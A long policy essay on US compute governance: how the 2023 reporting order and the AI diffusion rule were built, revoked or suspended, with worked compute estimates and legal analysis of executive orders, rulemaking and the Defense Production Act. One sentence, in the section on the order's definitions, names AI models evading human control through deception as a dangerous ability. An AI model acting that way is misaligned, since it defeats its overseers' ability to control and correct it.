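# The reversal of US compute reporting and the AI diffusion rule: can compute governance survive political change?

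## Compute, insurance and how US rules are made and unmade

In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that had required AI developers to report very large training runs and computing clusters to the federal government. Four months later the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). It did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026. Both measures dated from the Biden administration and tried to govern AI through the processing power behind it. A common defence of such measures is that they prepare a government for dangers that may be years away. This defence is weaker if the measures are unlikely to last, and their chances of lasting depend a good deal on their legal form.

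### Compute as a point of control

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. The usual measure of a training run's compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, which exceeds 10^25 for the largest models. The argument for governing AI through compute comes chiefly from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. AI needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but compute requires chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and plug in.

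On their account, compute has four properties that governments can use. It is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to ship a chip, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count chips and operations. Its supply chain is also extremely concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government can use these properties to see who is developing what (visibility), influence who gets to build (allocation) and compel compliance with its rules (enforcement).

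The case for compute governance has weaknesses, several of which Sastry and colleagues listed themselves. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, some dangerous specialised models need little of it, and controls encourage smuggling and evasion. Measurement is also less settled than the word "quantifiable" suggests. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the American, European and British approaches all rely on figures that companies report about themselves. Software can distinguish AI training from other data-centre work with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide the training.

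A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. The two leading examples in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) are the 2023 order, which used 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10^25. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposals for international AI agreements, separates thresholds that forbid an activity from thresholds that trigger licensing or monitoring. Aguirre's proposal, one of those compared, does both. Developers would need a licence or a monitor above 10^25 operations and could not exceed 10^27. The proposal also caps speed at 10^20 operations per second, which means a cluster would need at least about 116 days to reach the 10^27 limit.

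A compute threshold is attractive because it exempts almost everyone. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and those only once or twice a year. The drawback is that compute is only a proxy for risk. Regulators can measure it, but the models above the threshold may not be the dangerous ones.

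In the United States, much of this work falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and industrial surveys. Its export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), and one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, scores about 15,800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS began to require a licence for chips that an exporter knows will go into certain data centres. The rule covers data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP of computing, roughly 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

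### The insurance argument

A policy works as insurance when a government pays for it now because it would be valuable if a danger that may never arrive does arrive. Applied to compute, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe.
2. If it proves hard, governments will have great need of visibility and control over the compute behind the most capable systems.
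3. The means of visibility and control take years to build.
4. So governments should start building them before they know whether they will need them.

The insurance argument does not require anyone to predict a disaster. If safety turns out to be easy, the government has wasted some money and some goodwill with industry, but if it is hard, a government without the tools may have no time left to acquire them. The risk is that the government builds the wrong tools. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report to describe the problem that officials who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The insurance argument favors acting early, and it is more convincing for cheap measures such as reporting than for expensive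 ones such as a worldwide licensing system.

Cloud companies already keep billing and usage records that would show large training runs, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. According to an estimate he cites, meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips, a total of five and a half to eight years. He adds that the opportunity for hardware controls may be closing, because they are practical only while so few firms make the chips.

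The list also omits the premise that what a government builds early will still exist when the danger comes. Americans elect a president every four years, so a programme that takes five and a half years to give full protection must survive at least one presidential election, and one that takes eight must survive two. A new president can all but abandon much of what the last one set up, whereas a homeowner's insurer normally cannot cancel a policy mid-term because its management has changed.

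### Four measures of durability

"Still exists" can mean several things. A rule can stay on the books while nobody applies it, and a team of specialists can outlast the order that created it. It helps to keep four measures of survival separate.

**Legal survival** is whether a rule is still law and still enforced. A rule can remain law without being enforced. In May 2025, Commerce told its enforcement staff not to apply the diffusion rule, but a year later the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, describes the department as "operating as if the rule were already rescinded".

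**Operating continuity** is whether the staff, data and reporting channels behind a rule keep working. Since December 2020, federal agencies have had to keep inventories of the AI systems they use. A 2024 memorandum also required them to notify people affected by those systems and let them opt out, but its April 2025 replacement dropped both duties. Gaikwad and colleagues recount that the inventories continued through each change. Agencies also often fail to carry out requirements that exist on paper. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements, though some of the others may have been implemented without leaving a public record.

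**Technical currency** is whether a rule's thresholds and definitions still cover the systems its drafters had in mind. Existing thresholds count training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) found none that attaches a duty to inference, the compute a model uses when people run it. Yet developers increasingly improve results by letting models compute for longer on each answer and by adding reinforcement learning after the initial "pre-training". For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models, including when it was set high enough to cover only one. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about twenty months.

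**Recoverability** is how quickly and fully a government could put a removed rule back. Export controls can sometimes be restored within days. The November 2026 rule, which also added new controls, restored earlier licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries. BIS filed it for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th. Replacing staff takes longer than restoring a rule's text, however, and a reporting office that has lost its staff and two years of data does not regain either on the day a president signs a new order.

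### From executive order to statute

How easily a new administration can reverse a policy depends largely on how it was made. The usual instruments, from roughly easiest to hardest to undo, are executive orders, agency guidance, proposed rules, interim final rules, final rules and statutes.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Its authority must come from the Constitution or from a law in which Congress delegates power to the president. One such law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress renews for limited periods and which, among other things, lets the president demand information from industry. An order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it immediately, for any reason, by signing another. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from Congress's research service, gives the example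 of an order requiring federal contractors to post a notice about union membership. George H. W. Bush issued it in April 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on power it delegated, or refuse to fund it, though a president who supports the order can veto the bill. Congress can make an order last by writing its terms into statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia.

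Agency guidance explains how an agency reads the law or means to use its powers, without creating new obligations. The agency can normally withdraw it without asking anyone, but guidance can still last a long time. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside export controls, and it reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. The opinion held for nearly eighteen years, until the new rule on data centres materially narrowed it in November 2026, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The instruments are ordered by how hard they are to remove, not by how likely anybody is to want to remove them.

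A proposed rule is a draft that an agency publishes for comment. It binds nobody, and a new administration can drop it about as easily as guidance. It ranks above guidance only because it is a step towards a final rule, which is harder to remove. Since Ronald Reagan, presidents who took over from the other party have routinely frozen unfinished rules in their first days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024). Rules that an agency has completed but not yet published are also vulnerable, although a federal appeals court held in 2022 that a rule counts as final once it goes on public inspection.

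Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule that usually takes effect at least 30 days later. Repealing the rule requires the same steps, which typically take around a year, according to Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration*. Postponing a published rule generally requires them too. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that, for a repeal to survive in court, the agency must acknowledge that it is changing course, give good reasons, address earlier factual findings that point the other way and consider anyone who has seriously relied on the old rule.

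Congress has a faster route. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can strike down a recent rule by a joint resolution, which special procedures make easier to pass in the Senate. The Act also covers rules from the last months of the previous administration. If the president signs the resolution, the agency may not issue another rule that is "substantially the same". This makes it the hardest kind of repeal to reverse, since an agency that repeals its own rule can still bring it back.

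An interim final rule takes legal effect when the agency issues it, and the agency takes comments afterwards. Agencies are supposed to have a reason for skipping the usual steps, such as an emergency, and to follow up with a proper final rule. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a study which found that agencies never finalised about 60 percent of the interim final rules they had published since the early 1990s. An ordinary agency that wants to repeal an interim final rule must still follow the Act or find an exception.

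The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) section on export controls exempts them, with narrow exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements on rulemaking and judicial review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore issue, suspend or repeal an export rule without a prior comment period, and a company that objects cannot use the Act to challenge it. In September 2025, BIS issued an interim final rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of companies on its control lists. Six weeks later, it suspended the rule with a single notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). An interim final export rule is not much easier to undo than a final one, because neither is very hard to undo. The diffusion rule and the rule that removed most of it were both interim final rules.

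The protection has weakened even for other agencies. Hart-Curran and Kranz say the administration claims the exceptions to public comment far more broadly than its predecessors did. They cite a Union of Concerned Scientists count in which about 31 percent of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025 skipped public comment. In 2026 a federal court rejected such a claim, striking down parts of an interim final rule on immigration appeals because the exceptions did not cover them, and the government appealed. But an immediate repeal can have most of its effect before a court rules on it.

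A statute is the hardest of these instruments to undo because a president cannot repeal or amend one alone. Unless a court strikes it down, Congress has to pass another law, with either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But a statute may include an expiry date, as the Defense Production Act does, and Congress can weaken a programme without repealing anything. It can forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a rule, usually for one budget year at a time, even though the rule remains law.

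## The compute-reporting requirement of 2023 and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Much of the order directed federal agencies to do things like write guidelines and prepare studies, but section 4.2 required some companies to report to the federal government. Companies that were developing very powerful models, or that had the computing clusters to train them, had to tell the government but did not need its permission to go ahead.

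### Who had to report what

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or had shown an intent to develop one, had to provide information on:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected these against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights
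- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power, even if they trained no models.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was hard to apply. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that were trained on broad data and performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. The order also required reports on planned models, but a company cannot be sure before training a model whether it will have such abilities.

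The order used compute as a stand-in until Commerce defined better technical conditions. The reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast links between the machines. The order also required Commerce to update these conditions regularly, after consulting other departments. On paper, this was a good way to keep the thresholds current, because an official could have changed them without a new order.

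### How a developer would count to 10^26

A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts. When an ordinary language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A proposed rule that BIS later published in the Federal Register (2024) counts that pair as two operations. To learn from the token, the developer's software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

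training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a lab plans a model with 500 billion parameters and wants to pre-train it on 22 trillion tokens. The calculation is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^13), or 6.6 × 10^25 operations. This is about two-thirds of the threshold, and if the lab stopped there it would have no training run to report. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For those, the lab would count only the parameters in use.)

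However, the proposed rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. Suppose the lab next applies reinforcement learning to 10 trillion tokens of the model's own answers. Learning from them adds 3 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Generating those answers takes another 10^25 operations, at two per parameter per token, and if counted would put the lab over the threshold at 1.06 × 10^26. The definition is broad enough to include generating the answers but does not clearly do so, and the lab would have had to ask BIS.

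The lab can check its estimate against its hardware. An H100's TPP of about 15,800 is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with, so the chip can do nearly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If the lab has 60,000 of them and gets 40 percent of the theoretical speed, which is reasonable for a large run, it will need about 52 days to do 1.06 × 10^26 operations.

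Whether the same lab would also have to report its cluster depends on the numerical precision used to measure speed, which neither the order nor the proposed rule specified. At 16 bits, 60,000 H100s have a theoretical maximum of about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, well below the threshold of 10^20. At 8 bits each chip is twice as fast, which puts the cluster over the threshold at 1.2 × 10^20. A cluster exactly at the threshold could, at full theoretical speed, complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. The cluster threshold was therefore rather high compared with the training-run threshold, which a lab with much less hardware could cross within two months.

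### The pilot survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Nine months later, the Commerce Department announced in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that companies had reported their red-team test results, their large computing clusters and their plans to train powerful models. The department did not name the companies or say how many there were or what share had answered in full.

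The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide, so BIS proposed a permanent reporting system in September 2024. The press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the January survey as a pilot.

Under the proposed system, a company would e-mail BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a reportable activity or planned to within six months. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would cover everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would reply with detailed questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.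 The duty would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including universities and the foreign branches of American companies, and to anyone located in the United States.

BIS kept the main threshold but changed several of the others.

| | Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Run mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
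| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Links between machines | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |

"Sparsity" lets chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Manufacturers often use it to advertise twice the ordinary speed, so excluding it prevented disputes over whether to count the doubled figure. The new networking figure would have exempted clusters with slower connections, while dropping the single-site condition would have covered clusters spread over several linked data centres.

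BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. This burden is trivial for firms that can afford a cluster of this size. BIS also planned to collect the answers under the paperwork clearance it already had for its other industrial surveys, so it would not have needed a separate approval.

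The more serious drawback was the risk of a leak. A file that records where the largest clusters are and how their owners protect their model weights would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to collect and store it.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. BIS never made the rule final.

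### Did the survey show that compute reporting works?

Supporters of compute reporting can make a reasonable case that it worked. BIS had a mandatory survey in place 88 days after the presidential order. The government identified the right companies, and they answered. Few companies were involved, and the burden on them was small. The Commerce Department listed the reports among its achievements.

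But this was one round of questions, and the quarterly system never operated. Its timetable could have let a company nearly finish a large run before reporting it. Suppose a company decided on 20 April to start a 52-day run on 1 June. It would have missed the April notification, so it would not have had to report the run until 15 July. The run would have ended on about 22 July, and the company's answers to BIS's questions would not have been due until mid-August at the earliest. Companies usually plan their largest runs further ahead, so BIS would often have had more warning. But the rule would have given the least warning of runs planned in a hurry, which are arguably the ones the government would most want to know about.

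The thresholds had hardly been tested either. BIS wrote in its proposal that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Companies were mostly reporting plans and hardware, so there had been little occasion to settle the difficult questions of what counts towards the total. BIS also put the number of firms above the thresholds at "between zero and 15", which is odd because it had surveyed these same firms more than seven months earlier. It may have chosen a wide range to protect their confidentiality, or it may not have known the number.

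The exercise also did not show that the government could catch a false report. The Defense Production Act (DPA), the law behind the survey, allows the president to inspect a company's records and premises, but the proposed rule did not use this power. It relied on e-mails and questionnaires, and a company that did not report a training run would have faced consequences only if BIS had learned of the run some other way. BIS might have compared the answers with chip sales or electricity use, but the proposal described no such check.

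Outsiders cannot judge how good the answers were, because the DPA forbids the government to publish them unless the president finds that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. Commerce's anniversary statement does not name any decision that the reports influenced. The order seems to have shown only that the government can get a handful of large companies to fill in a questionnaire about their compute. The insurance argument requires a system that stays accurate for years, even for a company that would rather hide its compute, and the survey offers almost no evidence on whether reporting can do that.

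### The revocation

Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order had been in force for less than fifteen months. Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, so companies had six months' notice that the reporting duty might not last.

Trump revoked Order 14110 through Order 14148, which the White House sent to Congress that March as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). By the White House's count, it cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Order 14110 is the 59th item, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section explains the cancellations by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and does not mention AI.

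A president can revoke an executive order without giving reasons, so nobody had to show that compute reporting was useless or too expensive. Anyone who wants to bring it back therefore has no official finding against it to overcome.

Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It required a review of agencies' actions under Biden's Order 14110, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. Trump's letter to the Speaker of the House of 17 March 2025, which formally reported the revocation of Biden's order, attributes it to Order 14148. So does the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which analyses a June 2026 order that contains some similar tasks. Some papers name Order 14179 instead, an understandable mistake because Trump's December 2025 order on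 state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also links the revocation to that order.

Order 14148 had its own review clause, which directed the heads of the White House councils on domestic policy and the economy to review everything the government had done under the 78 cancelled documents and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". The order does not mention the AI survey, the answers BIS had received, the staff who handled them or the proposed rule, so the effect of the revocation on each has to be inferred from its legal status.

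The proposed rule never took effect, so there was nothing to repeal. Because BIS wrote it to carry out Order 14110 and cited the order as part of its authority, a later administration could not simply finalize it. It could, however, reuse the definitions, the counting rule and the public comments, which took BIS most of a year to assemble.

BIS had already collected the survey answers when Trump took office, and the duty to keep reporting ended with Order 14110. The answers remain confidential because the DPA, rather than the order, protects them. They describe the clusters and training plans that companies had in early 2024, nearly three years ago, so they would now be useful mainly as a historical baseline.

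BIS kept its general power to survey industry. President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated the president's DPA powers to Commerce, which passed them to BIS. That order is not among the 78 documents that Trump cancelled, and BIS still runs such surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to industrial 3D printing.

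BIS could probably send AI companies another questionnaire within about three months of being told to, as it did the first time, so the survey would be fairly easy to restore. But BIS staff may not have kept up with training runs in the meantime. The official BIS named as the contact for the proposed rule worked in its Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, which is part of the side of BIS that studies defence industries in general. Such an office can keep operating without anyone who knows how to question a lab about reinforcement learning.

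### Foreign customers of American clouds

Foreign developers can rent computing power from American cloud companies instead of buying chips. The rules described so far would have made those companies report their clusters, but not what customers did with them, so Order 14110 also told Commerce to propose rules on foreign customers. American providers would have to report any foreign customer who used their service to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, giving at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass the same information to the provider. The resellers would also have to verify who their customers were and keep records of customers' names, addresses, means of payment, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they logged in from.

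The interim test was narrower than the one for American developers, because a training run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. If a foreign customer had trained the model in the example above on 60,000 rented H100s, the run would have exceeded the first threshold. The cluster would have fallen short of the second at 16-bit precision, so the provider would not have had to report the run.

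Commerce published its proposal in January 2024, within days of the survey, and had not finalized it when Biden left office a year later. Trump's revocation had a less clear-cut effect on the proposal than on domestic reporting, because the proposal had a different legal basis. It relied on the president's emergency economic powers, under a national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama declared in April 2015. It was also meant to carry out Order 13984, which called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Trump had signed that order on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

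The 2015 emergency and Trump's order, number 13984, both survived. The White House's letter of March 2025 states that the emergency remains in effect, and the list of cancelled orders begins with the next order, number 13985. The order that first called for identity checks therefore remained in force, while the one behind the reports on training runs was cancelled. The letter does not mention the proposed rule on identity checks. BIS has since found another way to reach some of the same customers, through its November 2026 export rule on data centres.

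### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Even if Trump had left Order 14110 alone, its reporting duty would have rested on a law that many people thought unsuitable. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to help the government meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Its best-known powers let the president make manufacturers fill government orders first and finance the production of essential goods. Critics objected that the act was never meant for AI safety, and asking a software company whether its chatbot could help somebody make a biological weapon seemed far removed from speeding up missile production. The government was not short of AI models in 2023, and the duty to report did not depend on having a defence contract.

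The reply to the critics is that the relevant part of the law is section 705 of the Act, a separate power to gather information. It lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as the president considers this necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. Congress specified that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Such a study does not require a shortage or a contract, and its purpose may be to find out whether a problem is coming.

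In its Federal Register notice, BIS tried to connect each kind of information to defence. Manufacturers were already putting AI into aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know how many companies could build the most capable models. It needed safety and reliability results because an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people. It also needed to know about security, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces relied on, and about dangerous abilities, because hostile states or terrorists might use the same models.

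The reply is convincing for the clusters. The amount and location of American companies' computing power is the same sort of fact as the number of their shipyards, which governments have always wanted to know in case of war. The reply is less convincing for the red-team results of a commercial model that no defence contractor has bought. BIS reasoned that contractors would probably use such models one day, or that enemies might, but the same could be true of a great many products. The permanent quarterly system also went beyond BIS's usual occasional surveys, though the words "require such reports" give it some support. A court might well have upheld all of it, because section 705 gives the president so much discretion, but Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the question.

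His administration does not object to the DPA as such. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) records that the administration used the Act to support mineral production in March 2025 and energy projects in April 2026. But those decisions used the Act's financing powers, so they are little evidence of how the administration would read section 705.

### A law with an expiry date

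Another weakness of the DPA as a foundation for long-term reporting is that most of it expires unless Congress renews it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, usually without incident. But it has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, once from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in autumn 2025.

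The Act's authority lapsed a second time from the end of 30 September 2025 until 12 November, when Trump signed the spending law described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). Four provisions of the Act are permanent, including the one that lets the president block foreign purchases of American companies. Section 705 is not permanent, so for about six weeks the president had no power under the Act to demand new information from industry.

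If BIS had finished its rule, one of the four quarterly notifications would have been due on 15 October 2025, in the middle of the gap. A company that ignored the deadline would have had a good argument that the government could not enforce it. Most companies would probably have reported anyway, on time or a few weeks late, because they expected Congress to renew the Act. A six-week gap would disrupt reporting only slightly, but during a ten-month gap, like the one in 1990 and 1991, a company could plan, train and release a model without having to report it.

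Since the lapse, Congress has renewed the Act only for short periods, whereas the previous two long-term renewals lasted five and six years. The law of November 2025 extended it to 30 January 2026, and the annual defence act, passed that December, extended it to 30 September 2026. Congress then included a further extension, to 11 December 2026, in a stopgap spending law. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and that it was signed on 2 September, four weeks before the Act would have expired. The extension prevented another lapse but added only ten weeks.

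These short extensions appear to reflect the general difficulty of passing a budget rather than hostility to the Act. Congress attached the latest one to a spending law that also renewed dozens of unrelated programmes, from grain inspection to cybersecurity, until the same day. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would separate the DPA from budget negotiations by renewing it until 30 September 2031. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service noted that by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Without a further extension, section 705 will expire on 11 December 2026, and a president who wanted to repeat the AI survey after that would first need Congress to restore the authority.

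## What the AI diffusion rule would have required

Order 14110 required American companies to report their compute. The AI diffusion rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a week before Trump revoked that order, would have controlled how much compute could go abroad and on what terms. The rule, published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), would have required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any other country, to send one on from one foreign country to another, or to transfer one within a foreign country. It also offered several ways to avoid needing a licence, or to be fairly sure of getting one.

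The AI diffusion rule favoured 18 close allies, continued to deny chips to countries under an American arms embargo, and rationed them to a middle group of all other countries. Older controls already covered China and some other countries, so the middle group faced the biggest change.

Because training the most capable models takes very large clusters, BIS thought it could let modest quantities of chips go almost anywhere and restrict only larger quantities. It expected the restrictions to delay the global spread of the largest clusters and most advanced weights, giving people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards. This reasoning is close to the insurance argument, though BIS was mainly worried about theft, smuggling and misuse by hostile states.

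The rule's legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rule did not depend on the Defense Production Act or Order 14110, although its preamble quotes the order's definition of model weights.

### From TPP to H100s

The rule set its limits in TPP, a chip's theoretical speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is:

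989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP stays the same. TPP therefore avoids the uncertainty about precision that made Order 14110's cluster threshold hard to apply. The licence requirement began at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of an H100's score, and also covered some weaker chips with high performance for their size.

Dividing a limit in TPP by 15,800 converts it into H100s. The cap for a country in the middle group, for example, was 790,000,000 TPP, or 50,000 H100s.

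| Limit | TPP | H100s (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Allied buyer whose certification must go to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 |
| Middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with the maximum increase for government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
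| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Each of these limits is within a fraction of a percent of a round number of H100s, which suggests that BIS chose the number of H100s first. But the rule limits computing power rather than the number of chips, so a buyer of newer, faster chips would get fewer of them. BIS still uses this measure in a rule on chips for China, which includes a limit of 21,000 TPP, or about 1.3 H100s (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

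### Close allies and embargoed countries

The allies were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS looked for places whose governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from leaking and whose firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list, which left others, such as Poland and Portugal, in the middle group.

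A company in one of these countries could buy any number of chips without a licence, as long as it and its ultimate parent had their headquarters in an allied country or the United States. The German subsidiary of an Indian company would not qualify. The buyer had to sign a one-time certification. Its wording, which was still in the federal regulations in August 2026 under eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, commits the buyer not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the favoured countries or rent those companies the computing power to train the most advanced models. The seller had to forward the certification to BIS only if the buyer's chips added up to about 16,000 H100s.

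For embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, the rule kept the existing policy that BIS would refuse licences by default. It treated Macau the same way. The policy also applied to companies headquartered in any of these places, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by building a data centre in Brazil.

### Rationing for the middle group

A buyer in the middle group could get up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A cluster of that many chips, running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, would need almost five years to perform 10^26 operations. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that it was still within its limit. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries.

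Larger orders would have needed a licence. BIS would normally have approved one until the country reached its cap, a total of 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, and would have refused after that. The cap was the same for India as for Iceland. BIS would have counted only the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025, minus any that broke or that their owners sold elsewhere. Small orders would not have counted towards the cap because they needed no licence.

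Each application would have needed a real purchase order, and licences would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four, making it harder for a company to reserve a large part of its country's cap for later use. A government could have raised its cap, up to double, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. When the rule was published, its list of countries that had given such assurances was empty.

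BIS also exempted some ordinary trade from licensing. Private companies outside the embargoed countries could receive chips for development, manufacturing or storage without a licence, but not for training AI models. Chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres were also exempt in most of the world.

### Validated end users

A data-centre company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user, meaning a customer that BIS had vetted in advance.

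Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country. It would let them build data centres anywhere except the embargoed countries and Macau under a single authorisation, within three limits:

- no more than 25 percent of the company's total AI computing power outside the United States and the allied countries
- no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group
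- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s could therefore put 250,000 of them abroad. Up to 125,000 of these could go to the middle group, with no more than 35,000 in any one country. The company would have to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data centre.

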